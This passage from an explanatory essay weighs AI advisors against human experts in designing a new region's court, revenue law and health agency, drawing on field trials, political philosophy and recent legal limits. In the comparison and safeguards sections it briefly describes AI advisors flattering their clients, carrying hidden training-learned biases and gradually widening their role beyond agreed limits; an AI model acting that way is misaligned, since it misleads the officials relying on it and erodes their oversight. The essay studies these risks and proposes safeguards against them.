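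An AI advisor can't buy Russian shares, but it could easily repeat the mistake Kraakman and colleagues described. Much of the writing on shareholders' rights comes from countries where courts already enforce them. A model trained on this writing may recommend a company law without mentioning that the law depends on such courts.

### Borrowed laws and lobbyists' bills

Human drafters constantly borrow from other countries' laws. The legal historian Alan Watson argued in the 1970s that borrowing is the main source of legal change. He also thought that a borrowed rule can work well even if the borrowers know little about the society it came from. Roman private law, for example, shaped legal codes across Europe many centuries after the Western Roman Empire fell. If Watson was right, an AI advisor that adapts another country's law is doing what good lawyers have always done.

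The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock are more worried about borrowing institutions. They describe "isomorphic mimicry", a term from biology for a harmless species resembling a dangerous one, which may help it survive. Governments similarly adopt institutions that look like successful ones but don't perform the same function. The region might create an audit office with a modern statute and a respectable organizational chart but no power to obtain anyone's accounts. Donors would see a reform even though officials carried on as before. The researchers recommend starting from a problem that local people have identified and trying small changes until something works.

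Language models seem well suited to this kind of mimicry because statutes and organizational charts are much easier to find in writing than accounts of how an office really works. The AI-written constitutions that Ricaud and Galushko collected often promised due process without specifying who would provide it. An assembly could make an advisor more useful by asking what each office needs to function and then checking whether the region has it.

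For an ordinary bill, the alternative to AI may be a lobbyist rather than an independent expert. NPR reports that interest groups and industry lobbyists frequently write bills that lawmakers adopt with few or no changes. A legislator without much staff could use an AI system to find the clause in a lobbyist's draft that benefits the lobbyist's client, or to write a competing draft. That would be an improvement even if the system were no better than an average lawyer. But the lobbyist can use AI too, perhaps to make that clause harder to find.

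### Trials of AI advice with real outcomes

In some randomized trials, researchers have given businesses AI advice, or help using AI, and measured how the businesses performed. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, reports an early trial in Kenya. From May to November 2023, the researchers followed 640 owners of small businesses, such as food stalls, farms and car washes. Half could ask a GPT-4-based business advisor any question over WhatsApp, and the rest received an online training guide. Four fifths of the owners had never used such an AI tool.

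On average, the AI advisor had close to zero effect on revenue and profit. But owners who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The evidence that the two groups differed is stronger than the evidence that the second group gained.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the researchers' explanation for the difference. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, a mix of generic suggestions and ideas tailored to the business. The weaker owners tended to follow the generic advice to cut prices and buy advertising, which reduced their margins without bringing in enough new customers. The stronger owners chose ideas that suited their situation. One car-wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers, and a cybercafe owner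 rented out gaming accessories.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a newer model might give less generic advice. But the trial showed that advice can harm the people who need it most, even when it helps others. If this applies to governments, a new assembly with a small staff would be at more risk than a country with an experienced civil service, even though the assembly needs the advice more.

Human mentors did better in a different trial. In *Marketing mentors helped Ugandan small businesses grow in a field experiment*, Nordqvist (2026) reports on a trial with 930 entrepreneurs, in which businesses paired with volunteer marketing professionals had monthly sales 51.7% higher and profits 35.8% higher than a control group. This doesn't prove that human advice is better, because the two trials differed in country, businesses and program. The mentors also spent time on each company's products and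 how they could stand out from competitors, the kind of tailored help that weaker Kenyan owners failed to pick out.

*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) is a registered trial of an AI mentor for 332 entrepreneurs around Kampala, half of them in a control group. It has no published results yet, and it doesn't include human mentors. A simple comparison of two groups of 166 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.31 standard deviations. The gap between strong and weak owners in Kenya was a little over 0.20, so the trial could miss an effect of that size unless repeated surveys make its estimates more precise. A larger trial, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, will test a farming chatbot in 600 Kenyan villages and measure yields and household income.

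In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) gave 515 startups access to AI. All of them also got technical training, but only a randomly chosen group received case studies of how other companies had reorganized their work around AI (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). That group found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest.

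Since both groups had AI, the trial tested the value of knowing where to use it, not the value of AI's own advice. The gains were also concentrated in the most successful tenth of firms. Suppose each group has 100 firms, and 90 of them earn $10,000 each. If the other ten earn $100,000 each in the control group and $271,000 each in the treated group, the treated group's total revenue is 1.9 times as high, but the typical firm gains nothing. That would be a good result for an investor with shares in all 100 firms, but an assembly designs only one court, so it should care more about the typical result.

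Observational data also suggest that new organizations benefit more from AI. *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, in bank data from 124,000 small businesses, firms at least eight years old gained nothing from using AI regularly. The firms chose whether to use AI, so the $47,000 difference may partly reflect better management at the firms that did.

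No published trial appears to have measured the results of AI advice on a government's rules or structure. An assembly that creates a court can't see within weeks whether it has helped and then reverse the decision, as a business owner can after lowering prices.

### Does AI solve the problem of local knowledge?

One old objection to institutional design applies to experts of any kind. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner can't have the knowledge needed to run an economy, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers will pay late, and a shipper knows which boat is leaving half empty. Prices let people act on such knowledge without reporting it to anyone.

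The political scientist James Scott extended the argument to states in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Governments simplify what they govern so they can measure it, and may destroy what they leave out. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easier to count and cut. The first crop grew well, but later ones did much worse, partly because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and deadwood that kept the soil healthy. Scott valued the practical skill that people acquire through long experience in one place, much of which they can't put into words.

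AI could weaken part of this objection, because it lets central designers process far more detail than before. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that sellers on a Chinese e-commerce platform did better with AI tools based on centrally developed models and platform-wide data than with local knowledge alone. Small sellers that adopted the tools raised their monthly sales by 51.6% compared with similar sellers that didn't. The smallest firms had the largest proportional gains, and the gains were larger in markets where demand was hard to predict.

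However, the platform already had complete records of what every seller sold, and sellers could ignore any suggestion that didn't suit them. The region's health agency could similarly have a model read every patient complaint, which no human designer would have time to do. But the agency still wouldn't learn that people from one village avoid a clinic because of an old feud if nobody had written about it. Once towns knew that complaints affected budgets, they would also have a reason to exaggerate them, no matter how much computing power the agency used.

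The Kenyan trial suggests having the AI system propose many ideas and someone with local knowledge choose among them. For the court, though, the most important local knowledge may be how far the region's politicians would go to control the judges. The politicians know this best, and some have good reason to hide it.

### Comparing the two kinds of advisor

The table compares human experts and AI advisors as sources of advice on the region's court.

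| | Human experts | AI advisors | Which is less risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Unknown for this task | Unknown for this task | Unclear |
| Correlation of errors | Similar training and fashions, but many separate people | A few models advise almost everyone | Human experts |
| Motives | Money, careers and clients | Approval learned in training, and developers' interests | Depends on how well the assembly can test for bias |
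| Accountability | Contracts, courts and reputations | Mainly the people who use or develop the system | Human experts |
| Cost | Up to millions of dollars for a team | Very little | AI advisors, especially for poor bodies |
| Speed | Weeks to years | Minutes | AI advisors, if people use the time saved for checking |

The closest evidence on error rates comes from business strategy. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had language models, 346 managers and three investors predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects all launched after the models' training data ended. The best model ranked about 79% of project pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for the best human forecaster. Along with AI's strong results in short-range forecasting contests, this result makes it hard to assume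 that human judgment is better. But Kickstarter pledges measure what people will pay for, and the totals are known within weeks. Predicting them is more like predicting whether voters will approve a constitution than whether the constitution will work.

Csaszar and colleagues also found that combining models with each other or with people didn't beat the best single model. To rely on that model, an assembly would have to know in advance which one was best.

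An AI advisor that makes fewer errors than human experts can still be riskier if its errors are shared, as in the earlier example of 20 regions that copy one design with a 10% chance of a flaw. Suppose separate human experts would give each region a flawed court 20% of the time, independently. Switching to the AI advisor then halves the average number of flawed courts from four to two, but raises the chance that at least half of the regions have a flawed court from about 0.3% to 10%. Each region still has a good reason to switch, because its own risk falls from 20% to 10%.

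Human experts' errors aren't independent either. Kraakman and colleagues were among many who recommended mass privatization in several countries. Experts also increasingly use AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment in which 758 knowledge workers did realistic consulting tasks. AI improved their performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as difficult. If a consultant asks the same model that the assembly uses, the assembly may pay for a second opinion that repeats the model's advice.

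An AI system's motives are easier to investigate in one respect, because an assembly can put the same question to a model many times with one detail changed, whereas a human consultant would remember the earlier questions. But people's conflicts of interest often leave evidence outside their advice, such as the investments in the Harvard case, while a bias from training may leave none. An assembly also can't prohibit a developer from having an interest in AI law, the way it can prohibit a consultant from owning shares.

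The Harvard case also shows the strengths and weaknesses of human accountability. The contracts defined a conflict of interest, a court could enforce them, and Shleifer and Hay were temporarily barred from the US aid agency's projects. But the settlement came around a decade after the advice, and it compensated the US government rather than Russians. No one had to pay for advice that was honest but wrong. With AI, responsibility tends to fall on the people who used it, as when South Africa suspended four officials over the invented references.

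Because AI advice is cheap, it can reach people who would otherwise get none. A town of 5,000 people can't hire constitutional scholars, but it can ask a chatbot how to organize its water board. For that town, an advisor somewhat worse than a good expert may still be much better than no advisor, though the results from Kenya suggest this isn't guaranteed.

### Good advice that nobody follows

Skeptics of the optimistic case reply that governments often have good advice and don't use it. Climate scientists have warned governments for decades, and governments have done less than those warnings called for. A head of government can ignore a recommendation they dislike, no matter how intelligent the advisor is. On this view, AI advisors would have prevented much less of the pandemic's harm than Shulman suggests, because some officials would still have wanted to hide bad news.

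Ignoring advice can limit both its harm and its benefit. In the previous section's example, a good court is worth 1 a year, a flawed one is worth −3, and the advisor's design has an 80% chance of being good. Always following the advice is therefore worth 0.2 a year on average. If the assembly rejects half of the designs at random, and rejected designs are worth nothing, the average falls to 0.1.

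But politicians' interests affect which advice they ignore. A good design for a court restrains the politicians who have to adopt it, so they may prefer a flawed one that lets them choose the judges. If the assembly adopts every flawed design but only half of the good ones, the average becomes −0.2, and the assembly would have done better without an advisor. Something similar seems to have happened to the weaker Kenyan business owners, who received good and bad ideas and acted on the bad ones.

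Shulman proposes making the advice public, so that voters can see which recommendations their leaders rejected. This could correct the bias if the advisor deserves the public's trust. If it doesn't, publicity would make it harder for a responsible politician to refuse a bad design.

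## Which decisions should people keep, and how can advice stay correctable?

Even an advisor that made fewer mistakes than any human expert would not automatically have the right to choose how the region appoints its judges. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" (cited in Rost 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). Knowing more than other people makes someone useful to them, but showing that those people should obey requires a further argument. People who agree on this can still disagree about how much of the work an assembly can hand over before the decision is no longer its own.

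### Dividing a constitution into steps

Albert and Frazier, legal scholars who have advised constitution-makers around the world, argue in their draft article *Should AI Write Your Constitution?* that the steps of constitution-making need different amounts of popular participation for the result to be legitimate. They think people could share some of these steps with AI, or even leave them to it. According to the podcast *Richard Albert & Kevin Frazier on Using AI to Draft Constitutions*, they also surveyed constitution writers from different countries and drew up a list of best practices.

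In the region, sorting ten thousand public comments by subject would need little participation, while choosing between a nominating commission and elected judges would need a lot. But whoever sorts the comments decides which complaints count as the same, so this seemingly clerical step can settle a question that the public was supposed to answer later.

Human secretariats already have this power, so it isn't a reason to exclude AI in particular. AI sorting is also easy to repeat, so a skeptical member could run the same comments through another model with different instructions and see whether the main complaints change. Dividing up the work therefore seems reasonable as long as people can reopen the early steps, which requires keeping the original comments and leaving time to revisit them.

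Bresciani and Palmirani (2024), in *Constitutional Opportunities and Risks of AI in the law-making process*, call AI "assistive" if it supports the people who make a law, and "decision-making" if a legal rule lets it make binding decisions without them. They find assistive AI much less troubling than many critics do, because parliaments already rely on experts whose reasoning members can't fully follow, and no constitutional democracy has banned experts from its parliament.

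Bresciani and Palmirani make a partial exception for AI that does what no person could, such as finding patterns in very large datasets. Other experts can publicly dispute a human expert's opinion. But if nobody can examine how an AI system reached its conclusion, members can only accept or reject it, which Bresciani and Palmirani compare to accepting a religious truth.

An obvious objection to their legal test is that people may approve whatever the machine produces. They reply that a member who always follows an AI system has still made a political choice, provided the member remains free to choose otherwise. This rule is sensible for a judge deciding whether a vote was valid, but it would also treat an assembly that had approved every recommendation for ten years as fully in charge. Aghion and Tirole would say the advisor had the real authority.

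### Whether AI wears institutions down

Hartzog and Silbey (2026) think no such division of labor can work for long. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that AI damages civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press even when people use it as its designers intended, and that protecting privacy and equality wouldn't prevent this.

Hartzog and Silbey describe three kinds of damage. The first is to expertise. Staff have to find and repair an AI system's mistakes, and even when the system gets a task right, the people who used to do it lose practice and have less to teach their successors. The second is to decisions, because developers end up making choices that officials used to argue about, and the occasions for objecting disappear. As an example of what people contribute, Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who refused to pass on a computer's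 false warning of an American missile launch. The third is to relationships. In a survey they cite, 42% of people who had received sloppy AI-generated work from colleagues came to see those colleagues as less trustworthy.

In the abstract of his response to Hartzog and Silbey, reproduced in *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, the legal scholar Andrew Perlman writes that they seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. He adds that real institutions often work badly and that AI might help with some of their problems.

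Perlman's question is worth asking about legislatures, which sometimes adopt lobbyists' bills with hardly a change. Hartzog and Silbey's argument that AI can only look backward is also out of date, because AI forecasters now nearly match teams of professionals at predicting events over weeks or months. Their claim that the damage is inevitable would need evidence from institutions followed over many years, which nobody has yet.

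However, Perlman's question can also count against AI. A legislature that has used AI for ten years should be compared with the same legislature after ten years without it, when more of its staff might still know how to write a law. Hartzog and Silbey are probably most useful as a guide to which inefficiencies to keep. For example, a drafter who has to defend a clause to a hostile colleague sometimes discovers that it makes no sense, and an assembly that uses AI can still require drafters to do this.

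### Reasons that citizens can follow

Rost considers a more extreme case, in which a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person or human institution, has binding authority over a limited area of government. Rost tests this arrangement against two ideas from political philosophy.

John Rawls's idea of public reason requires governments to justify their use of power with reasons that all citizens can assess. Rost distinguishes two ways an AI system could fail to meet this standard. Its reasoning might be opaque, meaning that people can't inspect it with the tools they have but could with better ones. Or it might be incomprehensible, meaning that people couldn't follow it even with complete access. Rost argues that no institutional reform would help in the second case, and that political theory would need a new account of what justification means.

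The second idea is Philip Pettit's definition of freedom as non-domination. On this view, people are unfree if someone could interfere with them arbitrarily, even if no one ever does. A perfectly kind superintelligence would still dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

Rost adds that the usual checks would fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. But explanations, hearings and sanctions are all useful only if overseers can judge how well the bank is doing.

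The best reply comes from another philosopher, Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do better at what they already have reason to do. They need to check its record, but don't have to understand its reasoning. Patients trust surgeons on roughly this basis. Rost accepts that this is the most promising defense of government by AI, but points out that people would need a way to judge the results for themselves, and that a vastly more capable system could influence the measures they used.

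Critics could also say that Rost chose standards a superhuman system was bound to fail, because they assume human equals. Rost answers that the standards don't reject everything, since existing institutions get mixed results on them. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that citizens should prefer a mediocre government they understand to a much better one they don't.

Today's advisors raise a milder version of the problem, because they have no power to decide and they propose rules in ordinary language. The assembly can meet Rawls's standard by giving reasons of its own. Any citizen can dispute a reason like "We chose a mixed commission so that neither judges nor politicians can fill the court alone," but not "The system predicts thirty years of independence," unless someone can explain and check the prediction. The assembly could therefore refuse any provision that no member can defend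 without mentioning the advisor. It would lose a few good ideas, but mostly ones whose merits it couldn't have confirmed.

### Legal limits in California and the Emirates

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. According to NPR, legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarize laws, and the amendment wouldn't completely ban AI from drafting them. The amendment would need two-thirds majorities in both houses and then the voters' approval. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill partly because voters would have the final say.

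A law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in its creation. Krell didn't explain who would decide this, or how. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a rule must be precise about what "can't be used by whom".

Suppose a legislator asks a chatbot for four ways to regulate electric scooters, reads them all, picks one and introduces the chatbot's text unchanged. A judge could reasonably find either that the legislator made the decision or that the chatbot did. The penalty makes this uncertainty harmful. A scooter company that disliked the law could sue to see the legislator's chat history, which would give legislators a reason not to keep one. A court might also strike down a good law because of how the legislator used a chatbot to write it.

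A narrower rule could require something that leaves a public record, such as having a named legislator explain each major provision at a hearing and answer questions about it. Legislators could memorize the chatbot's explanation, so this wouldn't prove that they had thought for themselves, but a court could at least tell whether the hearing had happened. Precision matters even more in a constitution, because correcting a bad definition of "replacing" would take another two-thirds vote and another referendum. Bresciani and Palmirani give a reason for using the constitution anyway. They argue that only constitutional provisions or a parliament's internal rules can properly regulate its use of AI, because parliaments generally control their own procedures.

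The United Arab Emirates' decree-law on AI in federal bodies, issued the same week, sets a similar limit for the executive. Al Bayan reports that AI may analyze information and prepare recommendations but may not replace the competent authority in exercising its discretion. Federal bodies must assess the risks before and during use, and people must review the output in proportion to the risk. If AI played a substantial part in a decision with legal effects on a particular person, the authority must tell that person.

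The decree-law exempts systems that only generate content, analyze information or make suggestions, and can't set a course of action or carry it out themselves. It therefore seems to exempt an AI that only advises on legislation. If an AI agent refused someone a trade license, the applicant would learn that AI was involved, but no one would have to tell the public that a model had suggested the licensing law, even though that law affects every applicant.

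### AI as a mediator

People can also use AI to help them work out a proposal among themselves instead of asking it for one. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments with a system for this, the Habermas Machine, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a review by some of the same researchers, explains how the system works and what it still can't do.

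Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model writes many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the top statements. The participants rank these and criticize the winner. The system then writes revised statements, and the group votes again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

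Participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterward. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion, but those written after the round of criticism gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight.

Designers still have to choose a voting rule. The researchers used the Schulze method, which always elects a candidate who would beat each of the others head-to-head, as Brook would in the region's race for governor. A different rule could favor a different statement from the same opinions. But the designers choose the rule openly and can change it, for example to give minorities more weight, which is harder to do with values that a chatbot absorbed in training.

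The method's main advantage is that participants supply the opinions and can reject the result. It is also fast, which matters because the region has one year. Tessler and colleagues contrast it with the reform of kidney allocation in the United States, where patients, doctors and advocates took twenty years to agree on a formula that weighs ten factors.

However, the Habermas Machine is designed to find statements that people will endorse, and people can endorse a court that won't work. Its developers deliberately left out any check that opinions rest on accurate facts. The system also relies on participants being sincere, although someone who learned how it responds might exaggerate a view to move the result. Nobody yet knows whether people would take part in good faith when real political power is at stake.

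A statement that a thousand people can accept may have almost no content. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a thousand residents into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could then check each stage. But if the majority decided at each stage, a view held by only 216 of the thousand could win, with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine is designed to do better than follow majorities, and seating people at random would make such a result very unlikely, but an organized group that could choose its own tables might manage it.

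Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* doubts that deliberation among detached individuals captures how democracy works. It cites French president Emmanuel Macron's citizens' assemblies, which appear to have failed to reduce discontent. This criticism is about assemblies rather than AI, but it applies to the region too. Even if residents agree on a statement about the court, the political parties that would have to obey the court haven't agreed to anything. Mediation is probably most useful at the start, for finding out how residents want to balance independence against accountability, and less useful for predicting which design would achieve that balance.

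### What each safeguard can and can't do

Disclosure is the easiest way to make hidden influence visible. If the assembly publishes the model's name, the prompts and the provisions it accepted unchanged, opponents can look for loaded questions, and investigators can find out where the flaw came from if an agency fails in 2040. Disclosure takes some clerical work, and members may ask fewer frank questions if their rivals will read them.

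Disclosure fails when people can't act on what they learn. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Rost discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a proprietary program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, provided they were warned about its limits. The warnings didn't show how the program worked. Readers would learn even less from a notice that AI helped with a bill once every bill carried one.

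A rival advisor can reveal options the first one left out, such as the fifth way to appoint judges. It works best if someone with a different interest chooses and instructs it. The assembly could give the opposition and the towns their own budgets for this, in keeping with Bresciani and Palmirani's view that all parties need equal access to a parliament's AI tools. Someone would also have to spend time resolving the advisors' disagreements, which is a bigger burden than the expense.

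Rival AI advisors may make the same errors or flatter their own clients. Disagreement between them is therefore more informative than agreement, because it points to a claim that someone should check by other means.

Recording an advisor's predictions before adopting its design prevents the advisor, or the politicians who followed it, from redefining success later. Suppose the advisor makes ten independent predictions about the health agency's first three years, each with 90% confidence, and the assembly promises to reconsider the design if three or more are wrong. The assembly then has only a 7% chance of reconsidering because of bad luck if the advisor really is right 90% of the time, but an 83% chance of reconsidering if the advisor is right 60% of the time.

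Such a promise is risky for politicians, because they may have to admit a mistake before an election. It fails if the agency compiles its own figures or if the advisor offers only easy predictions. The assembly can reduce both problems by having an outside auditor collect the data and letting the opposition choose some of the questions.

Pilots reveal a design's flaws before they affect everyone, but they also delay the benefits of a good design, treat residents differently in the meantime, and require the region to run two systems at once. They can also be too small to detect much. Suppose the region has ten health districts, whose average waiting times vary with a standard deviation of two weeks for reasons unrelated to their organization. If two districts try local boards, their average wait would have to differ from the others' by about three weeks before the assembly could rule out chance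 by the usual standard. With five districts in each group, the difference would still have to be about two and a half weeks.

Comparing how much each district's waiting time changed would help, since it removes the effect of lasting differences between districts. The assembly should also choose the districts by lot, because volunteers would probably be the best-run ones.

Sunset clauses end a rule on a set date unless the assembly renews it, so a flawed design can't survive just because nobody gets around to repealing it. A renewal vote every ten years could also remove flawed designs faster than good ones, which a higher amendment threshold can't do. If the assembly renewed 95% of good designs and 60% of flawed ones each time, 77% of the good designs and 8% of the flawed ones would survive five votes. But if members couldn't tell them apart and renewed 80% of both, 33% of each would survive.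 A sunset clause is therefore much more valuable if the assembly collects evidence between votes, for instance by checking recorded predictions.

Uncertainty about whether a rule will be renewed makes it harder for anyone to plan around it. Renewal can also become a formality, or the groups that benefit from a design may control the vote.

A time limit can apply to the advisor as well as to its designs. In an emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for at most six months. Cincinnatus dealt with the crisis of 458 BC in sixteen days and then resigned. Rost warns that the limit depended on a community that could enforce the return of power, and that modern emergency powers have tended to outlast their emergencies. To limit an AI advisor's term, each newly elected assembly could vote on whether to keep using it. The vote would mean little if nobody on the staff could draft bills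 without the advisor, so the staff should keep writing some themselves.

Finally, the assembly can reserve certain decisions for itself or the voters. This leaves people to make the choices between values, which evidence can't settle. It works best if they make those choices before the advisor proposes designs, because afterward they may adopt whatever priorities the favored design implies. Reserving decisions takes time, and people may decide badly.

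The reserved list may also shrink. Rost describes three ways a capable system's role can grow: legislatures hand over another subject because the last one went well, a crisis justifies exceeding the agreed limits, or a problem crosses the boundary between subjects. Each step can be reasonable by itself. An assembly that had let its advisor redesign the health budget might find it odd to refuse advice on how much the towns should contribute. If it accepted that advice, it would be close to letting the advisor set the revenue formula.

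### The region's three choices

The table shows one way to combine these safeguards.

| | Constitutional court | Revenue law | Health agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people decide first | How independent judges should be of elected politicians | How much richer towns should give to poorer ones | Which services every district must offer |
| What AI advisors do | List options and search the draft for deadlocks | Calculate each town's gains and losses under several formulas | Propose designs and make recorded predictions |
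| Who approves the design | The assembly, then the voters | The assembly, after the towns have had a chance to object | The assembly, after a pilot |
| How people can correct it | A public review every ten years, with changes applying only to future judges | A formula that expires after six years | Rules set in advance for expanding or ending the pilot |

The court shouldn't have a sunset clause. Judges who knew that the assembly would soon vote on their court's existence would have a strong reason to please the assembly, which the court is supposed to prevent. A scheduled review puts less pressure on sitting judges because it can't remove them, but it also gives weaker protection against a flawed design, since politicians can ignore its findings. Without a pilot or an automatic expiry, the assembly has to take more care before adopting a design. It should probably prefer a familiar one whose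 failures other countries have documented, even if the advisor rates a novel one higher.

A sunset clause suits the revenue law better, but the assembly has to decide what happens if renewal fails. If the region went back to equal payments per resident, towns that did better under them would have a reason to block any new formula. The law could instead continue each town's payments at 95% of the previous year's level until the assembly agreed, so that no town would gain from delay.

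The towns also need a real chance to object. Rost describes a European Union procedure for such objections. If national parliaments with a third of the allocated votes object within eight weeks that the matter of a draft law should be left to the member states, the European Commission must review the draft, though it may keep it unchanged. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a draft on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said this was because national governments didn't support it. The region could give its towns a stronger right, so that objections from a third of them would force a public hearing and then a second vote.

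The region can make the most use of AI advice on the health agency, because it can learn from mistakes there. The assembly might run local boards in five districts chosen by lot and keep a central office for the other five, while an independent auditor measures the results of both. The assembly should announce beforehand what results would lead it to expand the boards, keep testing them or close them. It can still meet the one-year deadline by passing a law that sets up the trial and postpones the permanent choice for five years.
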